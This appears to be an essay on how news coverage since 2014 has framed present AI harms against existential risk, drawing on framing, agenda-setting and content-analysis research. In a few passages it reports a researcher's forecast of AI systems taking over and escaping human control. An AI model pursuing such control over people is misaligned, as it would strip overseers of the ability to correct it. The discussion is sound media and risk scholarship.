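# How technology journalism has framed near-term and long-term AI risk since 2014

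## The two kinds of AI risk and how they entered the news

Since 2014, journalists who cover artificial intelligence (AI) have written about two kinds of risk. The first is harm that AI systems already cause, including biased decisions, deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), and the loss of privacy and jobs. The second is the possibility that far more capable systems could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Many editors and columnists have argued that existing harms deserve attention first. Others, including people who work on AI safety, think the press has treated the second kind of risk as science fiction. The dispute matters because coverage may influence what the public worries about and what legislators take up.

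### Present harms and existential risk

Present harms, which many writers call near-term or immediate risks, are the damage that AI systems already in use cause. A standard example is "Machine Bias", which the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016. Its reporters obtained the scores that COMPAS, a commercial program, had given people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether they would reoffend, and then checked who did. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company that sold COMPAS disputed the analysis. Still, a story like this has identifiable victims, a vendor, and records that another reporter can examine.

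The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, documents over 1,000 instances in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Because the database depends on what people notice and report, it shows that these harms occur but does not measure how common they are.

Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Definitions vary in scope. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes any outcome from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a permanent totalitarian regime, while *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes using the term primarily for extinction.

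A recent news story of this kind comes from Toronto, where the AI researcher Paul Christiano spoke on three evenings in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano began by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. A reporter covering this story has no victims to interview or court records to check. The news is that a respected researcher holds this view, and readers have to decide how far to trust him.

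### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The two kinds of AI risk are usually called near-term and long-term, but they differ in more than timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers used these terms and found four dimensions: whether the systems in question exist today or would be much more advanced, whether the consequences fall now or far in the future, how certain the impacts are, and how extreme they are. The first two both concern time, so for a newspaper reader there are three contrasts: whether a risk is soon or late, certain or uncertain, and moderate or extreme.

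A risk's timing, severity and uncertainty are often linked, but not always. Today's systems may have effects far in the future; Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Christiano's takeover scenario is extreme and uncertain, but it falls within three years, so "long-term" is the wrong label for it. The label fitted better in January 2015, when the AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* that most colleagues expected to need another 30 or 40 years to make computers behave intelligently. Walsh added that they had been saying so for the last 30 or 40 years.

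An editor who puts present harms first may be relying on any of the three contrasts, and one can fail while the others hold. The claim that long-term risks are far off weakens whenever forecasts move closer, but the risks can remain speculative even when the dates change. Their extremity is a reason to cover them, since a modest chance of an enormous loss may deserve more attention than a certain small one.

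Public arguments about AI have sometimes confused when a risk might arrive with whether it is real. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fears, citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus of the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with risks that were "immediate", which describes timing, and "tangible", which describes certainty.

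Some researchers reject the division. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the apparent disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake, because they are connected in many ways.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Media researchers distinguish two ways that news might influence its audience. The first is framing. According to Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" to promote a particular view of the matter. A complete frame defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy, though a text may do only some of these.

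Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When one option was described as saving 200 people for sure, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same option was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Each description gave only half of the outcome, so what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

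News coverage of the Toronto lectures shows the same thing. Constantin's article for the technology site The Next Web, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), has a probability and a company connection in its headline. (Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the maker of ChatGPT.) The summary under the headline adds Christiano's view that AI laboratories should stop their work on algorithms "right now". In Forbes Australia, the headline of Field's article, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), says the lectures "ring a three-year alarm bell" about AI too clever for people to control. It gives no probability and names no company, and the speakers appear as "AI pioneers" with "chilling messages". The first headline might make a reader wonder why a board member of an AI developer thinks this and what the developer will do about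 it, while the second invites alarm at the technology in general.

The other influence, agenda-setting, affects which issues people think are important rather than what they think about them. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Both Toronto headlines would have the same agenda-setting effect, since each brings AI takeover to readers' attention again.

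McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested Cohen's idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the issues that most concerned them, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also sorted campaign news from the papers, magazines and broadcasts that served those voters into 15 categories. The emphasis on the main issues in major news items had a correlation of 0.967 with the voters' judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

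The figure is less decisive than it looks. The tables list only five main issues, and a high correlation is more likely to arise by chance with five points than with fifty. Editors may also have been following their readers, or both may have been following the candidates. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations are consistent with an agenda-setting effect but do not prove one.

Agenda-setting researchers later began to study which attributes of an issue the news makes prominent. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw acknowledge in *Agenda-Setting Research* (2004) that this brings their work closer to framing. The distinction is still useful for AI because a newspaper can make existential risk more prominent while ridiculing it. Entman warns that finding a frame in an article does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

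### From *Superintelligence* to the extinction statement

Fiction has long featured machines that turn on their makers, but the modern news story dates from 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" while welcoming new predictive software for his speech computer, an irony that amused Walsh. The entrepreneur Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, credited Bostrom, Musk and Bill Gates with bringing the issue to public attention.

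In January 2015 Hawking and Musk joined leading AI researchers in signing an open letter. It made a mild request for research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial to people. An accompanying document listed short-term priorities, such as getting the most economic benefit from AI, alongside long-term ones, such as verifying the formal properties of AI systems. This early collective statement therefore did not present the two kinds of risk as competing. Walsh, who had signed the letter, used the occasion to point readers to autonomous weapons and the future of work.

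"Machine Bias" followed in 2016, as did open rivalry between concerns about the two kinds of risk. That year Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, wrote in the *New York Times* that worries about superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about present harms or action on them. Baum quoted Crawford's remark in October 2016, more than six years before the extinction statement.

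In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The dispute gave reporters a story about present harms that set a named researcher against one of the world's largest companies. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak openly about existential risk, he told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) treats the remark as typical of a discussion that keeps the two kinds of risk separate.

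OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage of AI then became more focused on risk. Mentions of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no further explanation also became more frequent, so some of the new alarm was not clearly about either near-term or long-term risk.

Two public statements then put extinction in the headlines. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called on laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google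 DeepMind.

Critics responded within hours. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to draw attention away from data theft, energy use and the scaling of biases. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called 2023 "the year extinction risk from AI went mainstream" and argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

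Over these nine years, the press mostly covered existential risk when prominent people made statements about it, and covered present harms through an investigation and an employee's dispute with an employer. A reporter can write up an open letter in an afternoon, but checking risk scores against thousands of arrest records takes months.

### Who in a newsroom chooses

Journalists who cover AI do different jobs. Technology reporters follow companies and products, so they almost automatically treat a launch or a chief executive's warning as news. Science reporters start from research and are more likely to ask what evidence supports a claim. Opinion editors publish arguments, and a columnist may rank one danger above another outright, which a news reporter ordinarily may not. Specialist outlets, such as the *Bulletin* or the AI newsletter Transformer, write for readers who are willing to read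 detailed coverage.

This sketch is based more on each news desk's purpose than on measurement. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Canada, where researchers found that news organisations covered AI more as business than as science and technology. Nielsen reports this finding in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and cautions that most such studies predate the boom in generative AI. If the pattern has lasted, many readers first encounter AI in stories about companies.

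Readers who go by a publication's name can also mistake opinion for technology reporting. The law professor Ryan Calo's 2023 essay in the science magazine Undark, which warned that "money and attention are finite", is an opinion piece, as are the editorials in the journal *Nature* that put present harms first. In March 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein told his audience that people from AI laboratories and government kept saying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at any cognitive task, was about to arrive. CJR's *Q&A* (2025) then examined what that claim means. It would be a mistake to treat Klein's view as that of the paper's technology reporters.

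### Two opposite complaints

At the end of 2024, Hashim, who edits Transformer and directs grants at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI, wrote in *The media reckons with AGI* that most journalists respond to the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff". He compared this attitude to newsrooms' decades-long failure to take climate science seriously. The media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the opposite complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the media was "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in mid-2023, when *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

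The dispute remains heated. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning of existential risk, Bode (2026) argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the "press obsession" with doomsday diverts attention from the failure of American regulators. Torres (2026) complained in *The Media Is Failing Us* that major outlets keep giving a platform to people who warn of extinction, while many journalists know little about the movement those people come from.

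Some of this criticism may reflect the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans on both sides of an issue to see the same coverage as slanted against them. But the critics may also be describing different things. Weiss-Blatt is mainly concerned with 2023 and Hashim with 2024. Hashim also objects mainly to the tone of coverage and Weiss-Blatt to its volume, and both could be right if newspapers ran many stories about extinction but dismissed the risk in most of them. Nielsen finds that AI coverage is generally led by industry and fairly positive. If so, both camps are arguing over the smaller part of the news that deals with risk.

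## What research on climate and health news leads us to expect

Hashim compared journalists' scorn for AGI to their long failure to take climate science seriously. Researchers have measured news about climate and health for more than forty years, which makes a careful comparison possible. Five findings from this research suggest what AI coverage would look like if journalists treated AI as they have treated other dangers. But AI differs from climate change and disease in important ways, so these predictions still need to be checked against evidence about AI news itself.

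### False balance

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) looked for it in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They found 3,543 news articles about global warming from 1988 to 2002 and read a sample of 636. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans were warming the planet, about 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 percent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which they considered closest to the science. The rest split almost evenly between articles that stressed doubt and articles that mentioned only the human contribution.

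In 1988 and 1989 most articles in the four papers emphasised the human contribution to global warming, and balance became the norm only in 1990. By then a small group of sceptics had become prominent, and government officials had overtaken scientists as the most cited sources. Boykoff and Boykoff also quote an earlier explanation, that balance is "a surrogate for validity checks". Reporters who lack the time or training to find out who is right can quote both sides instead.

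Boykoff and Boykoff's other measure is less convincing. Of 367 articles about what to do, 78 percent balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (Inkstain, 2008) reasonably objected that this conflates what the science says with what ought to be done. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but people who accept this may still disagree about who should pay to cut them. Whether present harms from AI should come before possible catastrophes is also partly a question of values, so an article that gives both answers equal space is not necessarily biased.

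Writers kept citing the 2004 study long after coverage had changed. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 articles that addressed the causes of climate change, 90 percent represented the science accurately, fewer than 6 percent were falsely balanced, and about 4 percent dismissed or played down the human role. The least accurate newspapers were conservative. In Canada, 71 percent of the *National Post*'s articles were accurate, compared with 97 percent of the *Toronto Star*'s.

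Part of this improvement may come from a difference in method. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, and they counted articles as accurate even if they only took human-caused warming for granted, as in a report on a senator's emissions bill. But the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* appear in both studies, and more than 90 percent of their articles in the later one were accurate. A change that large is unlikely to come from coding alone. McAllister and colleagues also cite Brüggemann and Engesser, who found in 2017 that journalists had begun to quote climate contrarians and dismiss them in the same article.

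If AI coverage follows the same course, the first warnings of extinction will run with little opposition. Once critics organise, reporters short of time will quote one person who fears extinction and another who does not.

But giving opposing views equal space is false balance only if expert opinion is lopsided. About 97 percent of relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change, and AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Giving worried and unworried researchers equal space might therefore represent the field fairly. Quoting a view only to dismiss it is reasonable with climate contrarians, but in AI coverage it would misrepresent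 the field whichever side the reporter dismissed. For the same reason, researchers doing a content analysis can count how many AI articles include an opposing view, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether those articles are accurate.

### What kills people and what makes the news

The psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published an early comparison of news coverage and mortality in 1979. They recorded how two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States reported causes of death in alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the results. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, or roughly 300 times as many per death. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long.

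Later researchers found the same skew with much larger samples. In 2018 Owen Shen and colleagues compared causes of death in the United States with their coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* from 1999 to 2016. Ritchie (2019) reports in *Does the news reflect what we die from?* that suicide, homicide and terrorism accounted for less than 3 percent of the deaths and more than two-thirds of the coverage. Heart disease caused about a third of the deaths but received 2 to 3 percent of the coverage.

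The latest comparison, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), compares deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website, three outlets with different politics. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths and received 7 percent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The three outlets differed little. In an account of the methods with the same title, Acisu (2025) reports similar results for a collection of more than 200 American news sources.

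The terrorism figure exaggerates the skew because the search included articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, while the death count included only the 16 deaths in the United States. One of the published search terms for heart disease also misspells "disease", so the search may have missed some articles. These flaws are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Acisu got broadly similar results from a simpler search that counted any article containing a keyword.

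Editors favor murders over heart disease because each murder is new and its victim has a name and a story. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. Our World in Data adds that outlets respond to what readers click on. That may be true, but readers have other interests too. In Shen's data, Americans' Google searches matched their causes of death much more closely than either newspaper's coverage did. People may look up cancer when they are worried about a lump and still click on a story about a murder.

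Death counts are a poor basis for judging whether the press overcovers AI extinction risk, as it does terrorism, and undercovers biased algorithms, as it does heart disease. Existential risk from AI has killed nobody, so by this measure even one article about it would be too many. The same would have been true of articles about pandemic preparedness in a year without a pandemic. Past deaths measure the harm a danger has done, which may be a poor guide to the harm it could do. There is also no reliable total for the present harms from AI.

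The preference for events over conditions should still apply to both kinds of AI risk. Among present harms, a celebrity deepfake or a fatal driverless-car crash is likely to get more coverage than a scoring program that quietly disadvantages thousands of people. Existential risk has no accidents to report, so it is likely to appear mainly when somebody creates an event by publishing an open letter, resigning or giving a lecture.

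A study by Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests a less obvious prediction, that the remedies articles mention vary with the kind of risk. Isch analysed 823,406 articles on 14 causes of death, published by major American outlets from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, report one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. According to the *Mortality risks blog* of CSSLab, the laboratory where Isch works, articles about sensational risks focused more on collective policy, while those about chronic diseases usually emphasised technology or changes in personal behaviour.

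If AI news follows this pattern, articles about extinction will discuss pauses and treaties, while articles about everyday harms will more often advise readers to check images carefully or learn new skills. Present harms could then receive more coverage and still seem less like a matter for government. The prediction may well fail, because some stories about present harms also suggest a need for regulation. "Machine Bias", for example, is about courts using a commercial program.

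None of this shows that skewed coverage gives people a skewed view of risk. Slovic and colleagues found that people's estimates of deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the newspapers. When they held the true number of deaths constant, the correlations were 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. But they warned that editors might be following the public's opinions about what is important, the same difficulty that McCombs and Shaw faced in Chapel Hill.

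More recent work casts doubt on the effect itself. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur revisits the claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones. Whether people overestimated a cause did not depend on how dramatic it was, either in two newer studies or in the combined data from those and the original. A university press release about the research (Becker, 2024) reports that deaths in people's own social circles mattered more. Pachur still thinks the media can influence how people see risks, but does not think distorted reporting necessarily distorts their judgement.

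News coverage could influence beliefs about some AI risks more than others. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot, or knows a person who has, can judge that risk partly from experience. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so coverage may have more influence on beliefs about existential risk than on beliefs about heart disease.

### The finite pool of worry

For the distraction hypothesis to hold, coverage must be lopsided and concern about one danger must reduce concern about another. The psychologist Elke Weber gave the second idea its usual formulation in a 2006 article on why global warming did not yet scare people. According to this "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so rising concern about one danger lowers concern about others. In one of Weber's examples, farmers in Argentina worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics,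 although the climate had become no safer.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test of this idea. If the pool of worry is finite, widespread fear of the disease in 2020 should have reduced worry about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The respondents' concern about climate change had hardly diminished, and they considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19.

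In a 2023 study, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues used social media posts and surveys to examine worry and attention separately. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose. Newspaper coverage of climate change also fell substantially during the pandemic. But people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended, if anything, to worry more about climate change as well.

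These results suggest that extinction warnings probably do not use up people's capacity to worry about deepfakes, which weakens one version of the distraction hypothesis. They do not rule out another version, in which the warnings could still take up front-page space or legislative committee time, and a worry that nobody is discussing may not lead to action. Present harms and existential risk also have more in common than a virus and the climate do, because both come from AI. An article can cover both at once, and a reader alarmed by one may become more suspicious of the technology as a whole. Hoes and Gilardi have since tested experimentally whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms.

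AI may also compete with climate change for attention. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets through Media Cloud, an open-source platform that Our World in Data also used. From January 2025 to June 2026, about 10 percent of stories mentioned AI, about 2 percent mentioned climate change, and only about 0.05 percent mentioned both.

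Fewer stories mention both AI and climate change than chance would predict. If the two subjects appeared independently, about 0.2 percent of stories would mention both (10 percent of 2 percent). The actual share is a quarter of that, even though the climate impact of AI's data centres is hotly debated. Most outlets seem to have treated AI and climate change as separate stories.

Simon's figures do not show that AI pushed climate change out of the news. If it had, climate coverage would have fallen as AI coverage rose, but in this period AI stayed at around 10 percent and climate at around 2 percent. The 10 percent includes every mention of AI, counting a story about a company's profits the same as one about a biased hiring program, so it does not measure how much of the coverage concerned near-term or long-term risk.

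### Cycles of attention and amplified risks

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can solve the problem. Enthusiasm fades as people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Attention moves to another problem, and the old one returns to the news only occasionally. Downs thought the cycle most likely for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements benefiting many or powerful people, and are not exciting in themselves.

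Katherine McComas and James Shanahan looked for such a cycle in *New York Times* and *Washington Post* coverage of global warming from 1980 to 1995. They found that articles about its dangers became more prominent as attention rose. Controversy among scientists became prominent when attention peaked, and the costs of acting received more notice then and during the decline. Shanahan, McComas and Dominique Brossard found the pattern much less clearly in French coverage than in American coverage. The decline was not permanent, and climate coverage rose fairly steadily from 2014 to 2021, apart from a dip during the pandemic.

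Downs's model predicts that coverage of extinction risk will fall from its 2023 peak as people realise that a pause would cost companies money and deprive users of new products. Coverage should then return in shorter bursts. But existential risk fits the model awkwardly. If it is real, it threatens everyone and not just a minority, and few subjects are more exciting. AI companies also keep releasing more capable systems, which gives reporters new reasons to raise the question. Many present harms fit the model better, because they fall on a minority while other people enjoy the products, so they may be the ones that fade from the news.

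Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, offered a different account in 1988, which they called the social amplification of risk. They argued that information about a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, reporters, officials and campaign groups. Each can make the risk seem larger or smaller than experts judge it to be, and the reaction can then have effects of its own. A standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power.

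Ortwin Renn, Kasperson and others tested parts of this account on 128 hazard events and found that public reactions depended more on how many people were exposed than on how many were hurt. That would lead us to expect stronger reactions to existential risk, to which everyone is exposed. But the framework allows for risks to shrink as well as grow, so someone who already knows the outcome can make almost any history fit it.

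The debate over recombinant DNA in the 1970s may be the closest precedent for AI. Biologists learning to combine genes from different organisms publicly raised the remote possibility that a new organism would escape and cause harm. At first people praised them for their responsibility. Then, according to an account quoted by Slovic and colleagues, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many participants forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists who had raised them ended up vilified. Slovic and colleagues say that leaders in the field quickly regretted speaking out.

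AI researchers who sign statements about extinction are taking a similar gamble. We can't infer from the precedent whether they are right. Recombinant DNA caused no catastrophe, but that could be because the danger was always negligible or because researchers took precautions. Biologists also gained evidence from years of laboratory work that their techniques were safer than some had feared, whereas AI developers keep building systems with new abilities.

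News organisations can also play a risk down. Singer and Endreny, in *Reporting on Risk*, found that none of the numerous space shuttle stories in the period they monitored mentioned any risks. That changed after Challenger exploded in 1986. Singer and Endreny concluded that the media probably do not initiate changes in how they define hazards, and that their sources ordinarily do. If this is true of AI, most stories about a new product will leave out its dangers until something goes wrong, and the balance of coverage between present harms and existential risk will depend heavily on who talks to reporters.

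### Fear and distance

The remaining research concerns how alarming messages affect readers. Climate campaigners have long argued about fear appeals, which describe a threat to persuade people to act. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported how people in Britain responded to images of climate change. Frightening pictures attracted attention but tended to make people feel that the problem was remote or beyond their control.

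The wider evidence is more favourable to fear appeals. In a 2015 review, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the direction the message recommended. They worked better when the message also assured people that they could take the recommended action. The reviewers found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired.

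This research suggests that extinction stories will raise concern, but will lead to action mainly when they offer a remedy that readers believe in. Health messages usually ask people to do something for themselves, such as take a test or stop smoking. An article about AI takeover can recommend little except support for a policy, and its reporter may not want to recommend anything. Most experiments also measure the effect of a single message soon after people see it, which is very different from reading headlines for years.

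Psychological distance is the sense that something is far away in time or space, affects people unlike oneself, or may not happen at all. It helps explain why an editor might expect readers to care more about deepfakes than about extinction, because deepfakes already exist and affect people like those readers. In a survey of 1,822 people in Britain, published in 2012, Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that those who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects in distant, poorer countries were also more prepared to act. In 2023 Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated how distant climate change seems to people. Most people already saw it as happening now and near them, and making it seem closer did not consistently lead them to do more.

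Christiano's AI takeover scenario is near in time, but it may still feel remote because nothing like it has happened. If doubt is the form of distance that matters most, moving the forecast from 2050 to 2029 will do little to make readers rank extinction above harms they have already seen.

### Predictions for AI news

| Research | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
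| False balance | News reports of extinction warnings usually quote someone who disagrees, more often as critics organise | Most reports contain both views, and the share grows | Most give one view, or quote the other only to dismiss it |
| News and mortality | Events get more coverage than lasting conditions | Scandals and accidents outnumber stories on bias; extinction stories cluster around statements and resignations | Slow, widespread harms get as much coverage, or extinction stories appear steadily |
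| Isch on remedies | Extinction stories discuss policy, and stories on everyday harms discuss personal precautions | The remedies differ in this way | Stories on present harms call for regulation at least as often |
| Finite attention | Extinction stories displace stories on present harms | Coverage of present harms falls when extinction coverage peaks | Both rise together |
| Finite pool of worry | Extinction warnings lower concern about present harms; the pandemic studies suggest they will not | Concern falls among people who read the warnings | Concern holds steady or rises |
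| Issue-attention cycle | Extinction coverage falls after 2023 and returns in shorter bursts | A peak, a decline and brief revivals | Coverage stays high or keeps growing |
| Singer and Endreny on sources | Coverage of risk follows what prominent sources say | Changes in emphasis come after public statements by experts, companies or officials | Reporters' own investigations usually come first |
| Fear and distance | Extinction stories raise concern, but readers still rank present harms higher | Both results appear in experiments and polls | Concern does not move, or extinction overtakes present harms |

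## Counting AI risk in the news, 2014 to 2022

Hashim thinks journalists dismissed existential risk, and Weiss-Blatt thinks they were flooded with it. Counting articles ought to help settle the dispute, and researchers had been doing that for years before ChatGPT. In their method, content analysis, they gather a defined set of news texts (a corpus), sort it into categories by fixed rules, and report how much falls into each. The results are useful but depend heavily on which risks each team thought to look for.

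### How to count articles

A broad keyword search returns many irrelevant articles. Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, searched Austrian news from 1991 to 2018 for any mention of robots, algorithms, automation or AI, and found 45,034 articles. They read a random sample of 1,500 and discarded more than a fifth. One discarded article was about ski jumpers "automating" their jumps, and another only listed the film *A.I.* in the television schedule.

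A narrow search has the opposite problem and misses relevant articles. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would miss an investigation of a sentencing program if the reporter called the program an algorithm or just software. This could bias the results, because journalists' choice of term varies with the kind of story. In the Austrian sample, 61 percent of articles about algorithms mentioned a risk, compared with 48 percent of those about AI and 32 percent of those about robots. People who warn of superintelligence nearly always say "AI", so a search for that term probably finds a larger share of the coverage of existential risk than of present harms.

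The researchers then write a codebook, which defines each category and explains how to handle doubtful cases. Brantner and Saurwein started from categories in earlier research, revised them while reading 200 of their articles, and ended up with 21 kinds of risk.

Two people then code some of the same articles separately to check that they interpret the definitions the same way. The simplest measure, the percentage of articles on which they agree, is misleading for rare categories. If 15 in every 1,000 articles mention extinction, a coder who never marks that category will still agree with a perfect coder on 98.5 percent of articles. Researchers therefore prefer measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and roughly 0 in this example. Brantner and Saurwein's coders scored at least 0.85 on every variable.

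Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, instead paid three crowd workers to label each of more than 8,000 newspaper paragraphs. They used one concern, military uses of AI, to test how many of the three workers had to see a concern before it counted. When they required two votes, every label was correct, but they missed 41 percent of the paragraphs that belonged in the category. When they accepted one vote, they caught all of those paragraphs, but about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They settled on one vote, partly because some concerns were so rare that they did not want to miss any paragraphs about them. Their counts of rare concerns may therefore be somewhat too high.

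Reading thousands of articles is slow, so many teams use a computer to classify them. The simplest tool is a word list. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, treated terms such as "discrimination" and "racism" as signs of biased data. A list like this can wrongly count an article that mentions racism for some other reason. It also misses articles that describe the problem in different words, as when a search for "extinction" skips an article that only refers to "the end of our species".

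A topic model groups articles whose words tend to occur together, and the researcher then names each group. Standard versions ignore word order, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) points out. Such a model represents "humans must control AI" and "AI must control humans" identically. A rare theme can also disappear inside a larger group.

A large language model handles paraphrase and context better, so Piper and Pearman (2026) could use one in *The Many Morals of AI* to separate news about AI from news about Air India. But its answers can change with the wording of the question, so somebody still has to check a sample by hand.

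### One set of articles, four true percentages

Even a perfectly accurate count of articles can support opposite complaints about coverage. In a hypothetical year, newspapers publish 10,000 articles about AI, of which 1,500 mention some risk and 150 mention extinction. Editors prefer dramatic stories for the front page, and of the 100 articles that run there, 40 mention a risk and 20 mention extinction.

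| Articles counted | Total | Mention extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI articles | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| AI articles that mention a risk | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| Front-page AI articles | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Front-page AI articles that mention a risk | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Critics who agree with Hashim can cite the 98.5 percent of AI coverage that did not mention extinction, while those who agree with Weiss-Blatt can cite the half of all front-page stories about AI risk that did.

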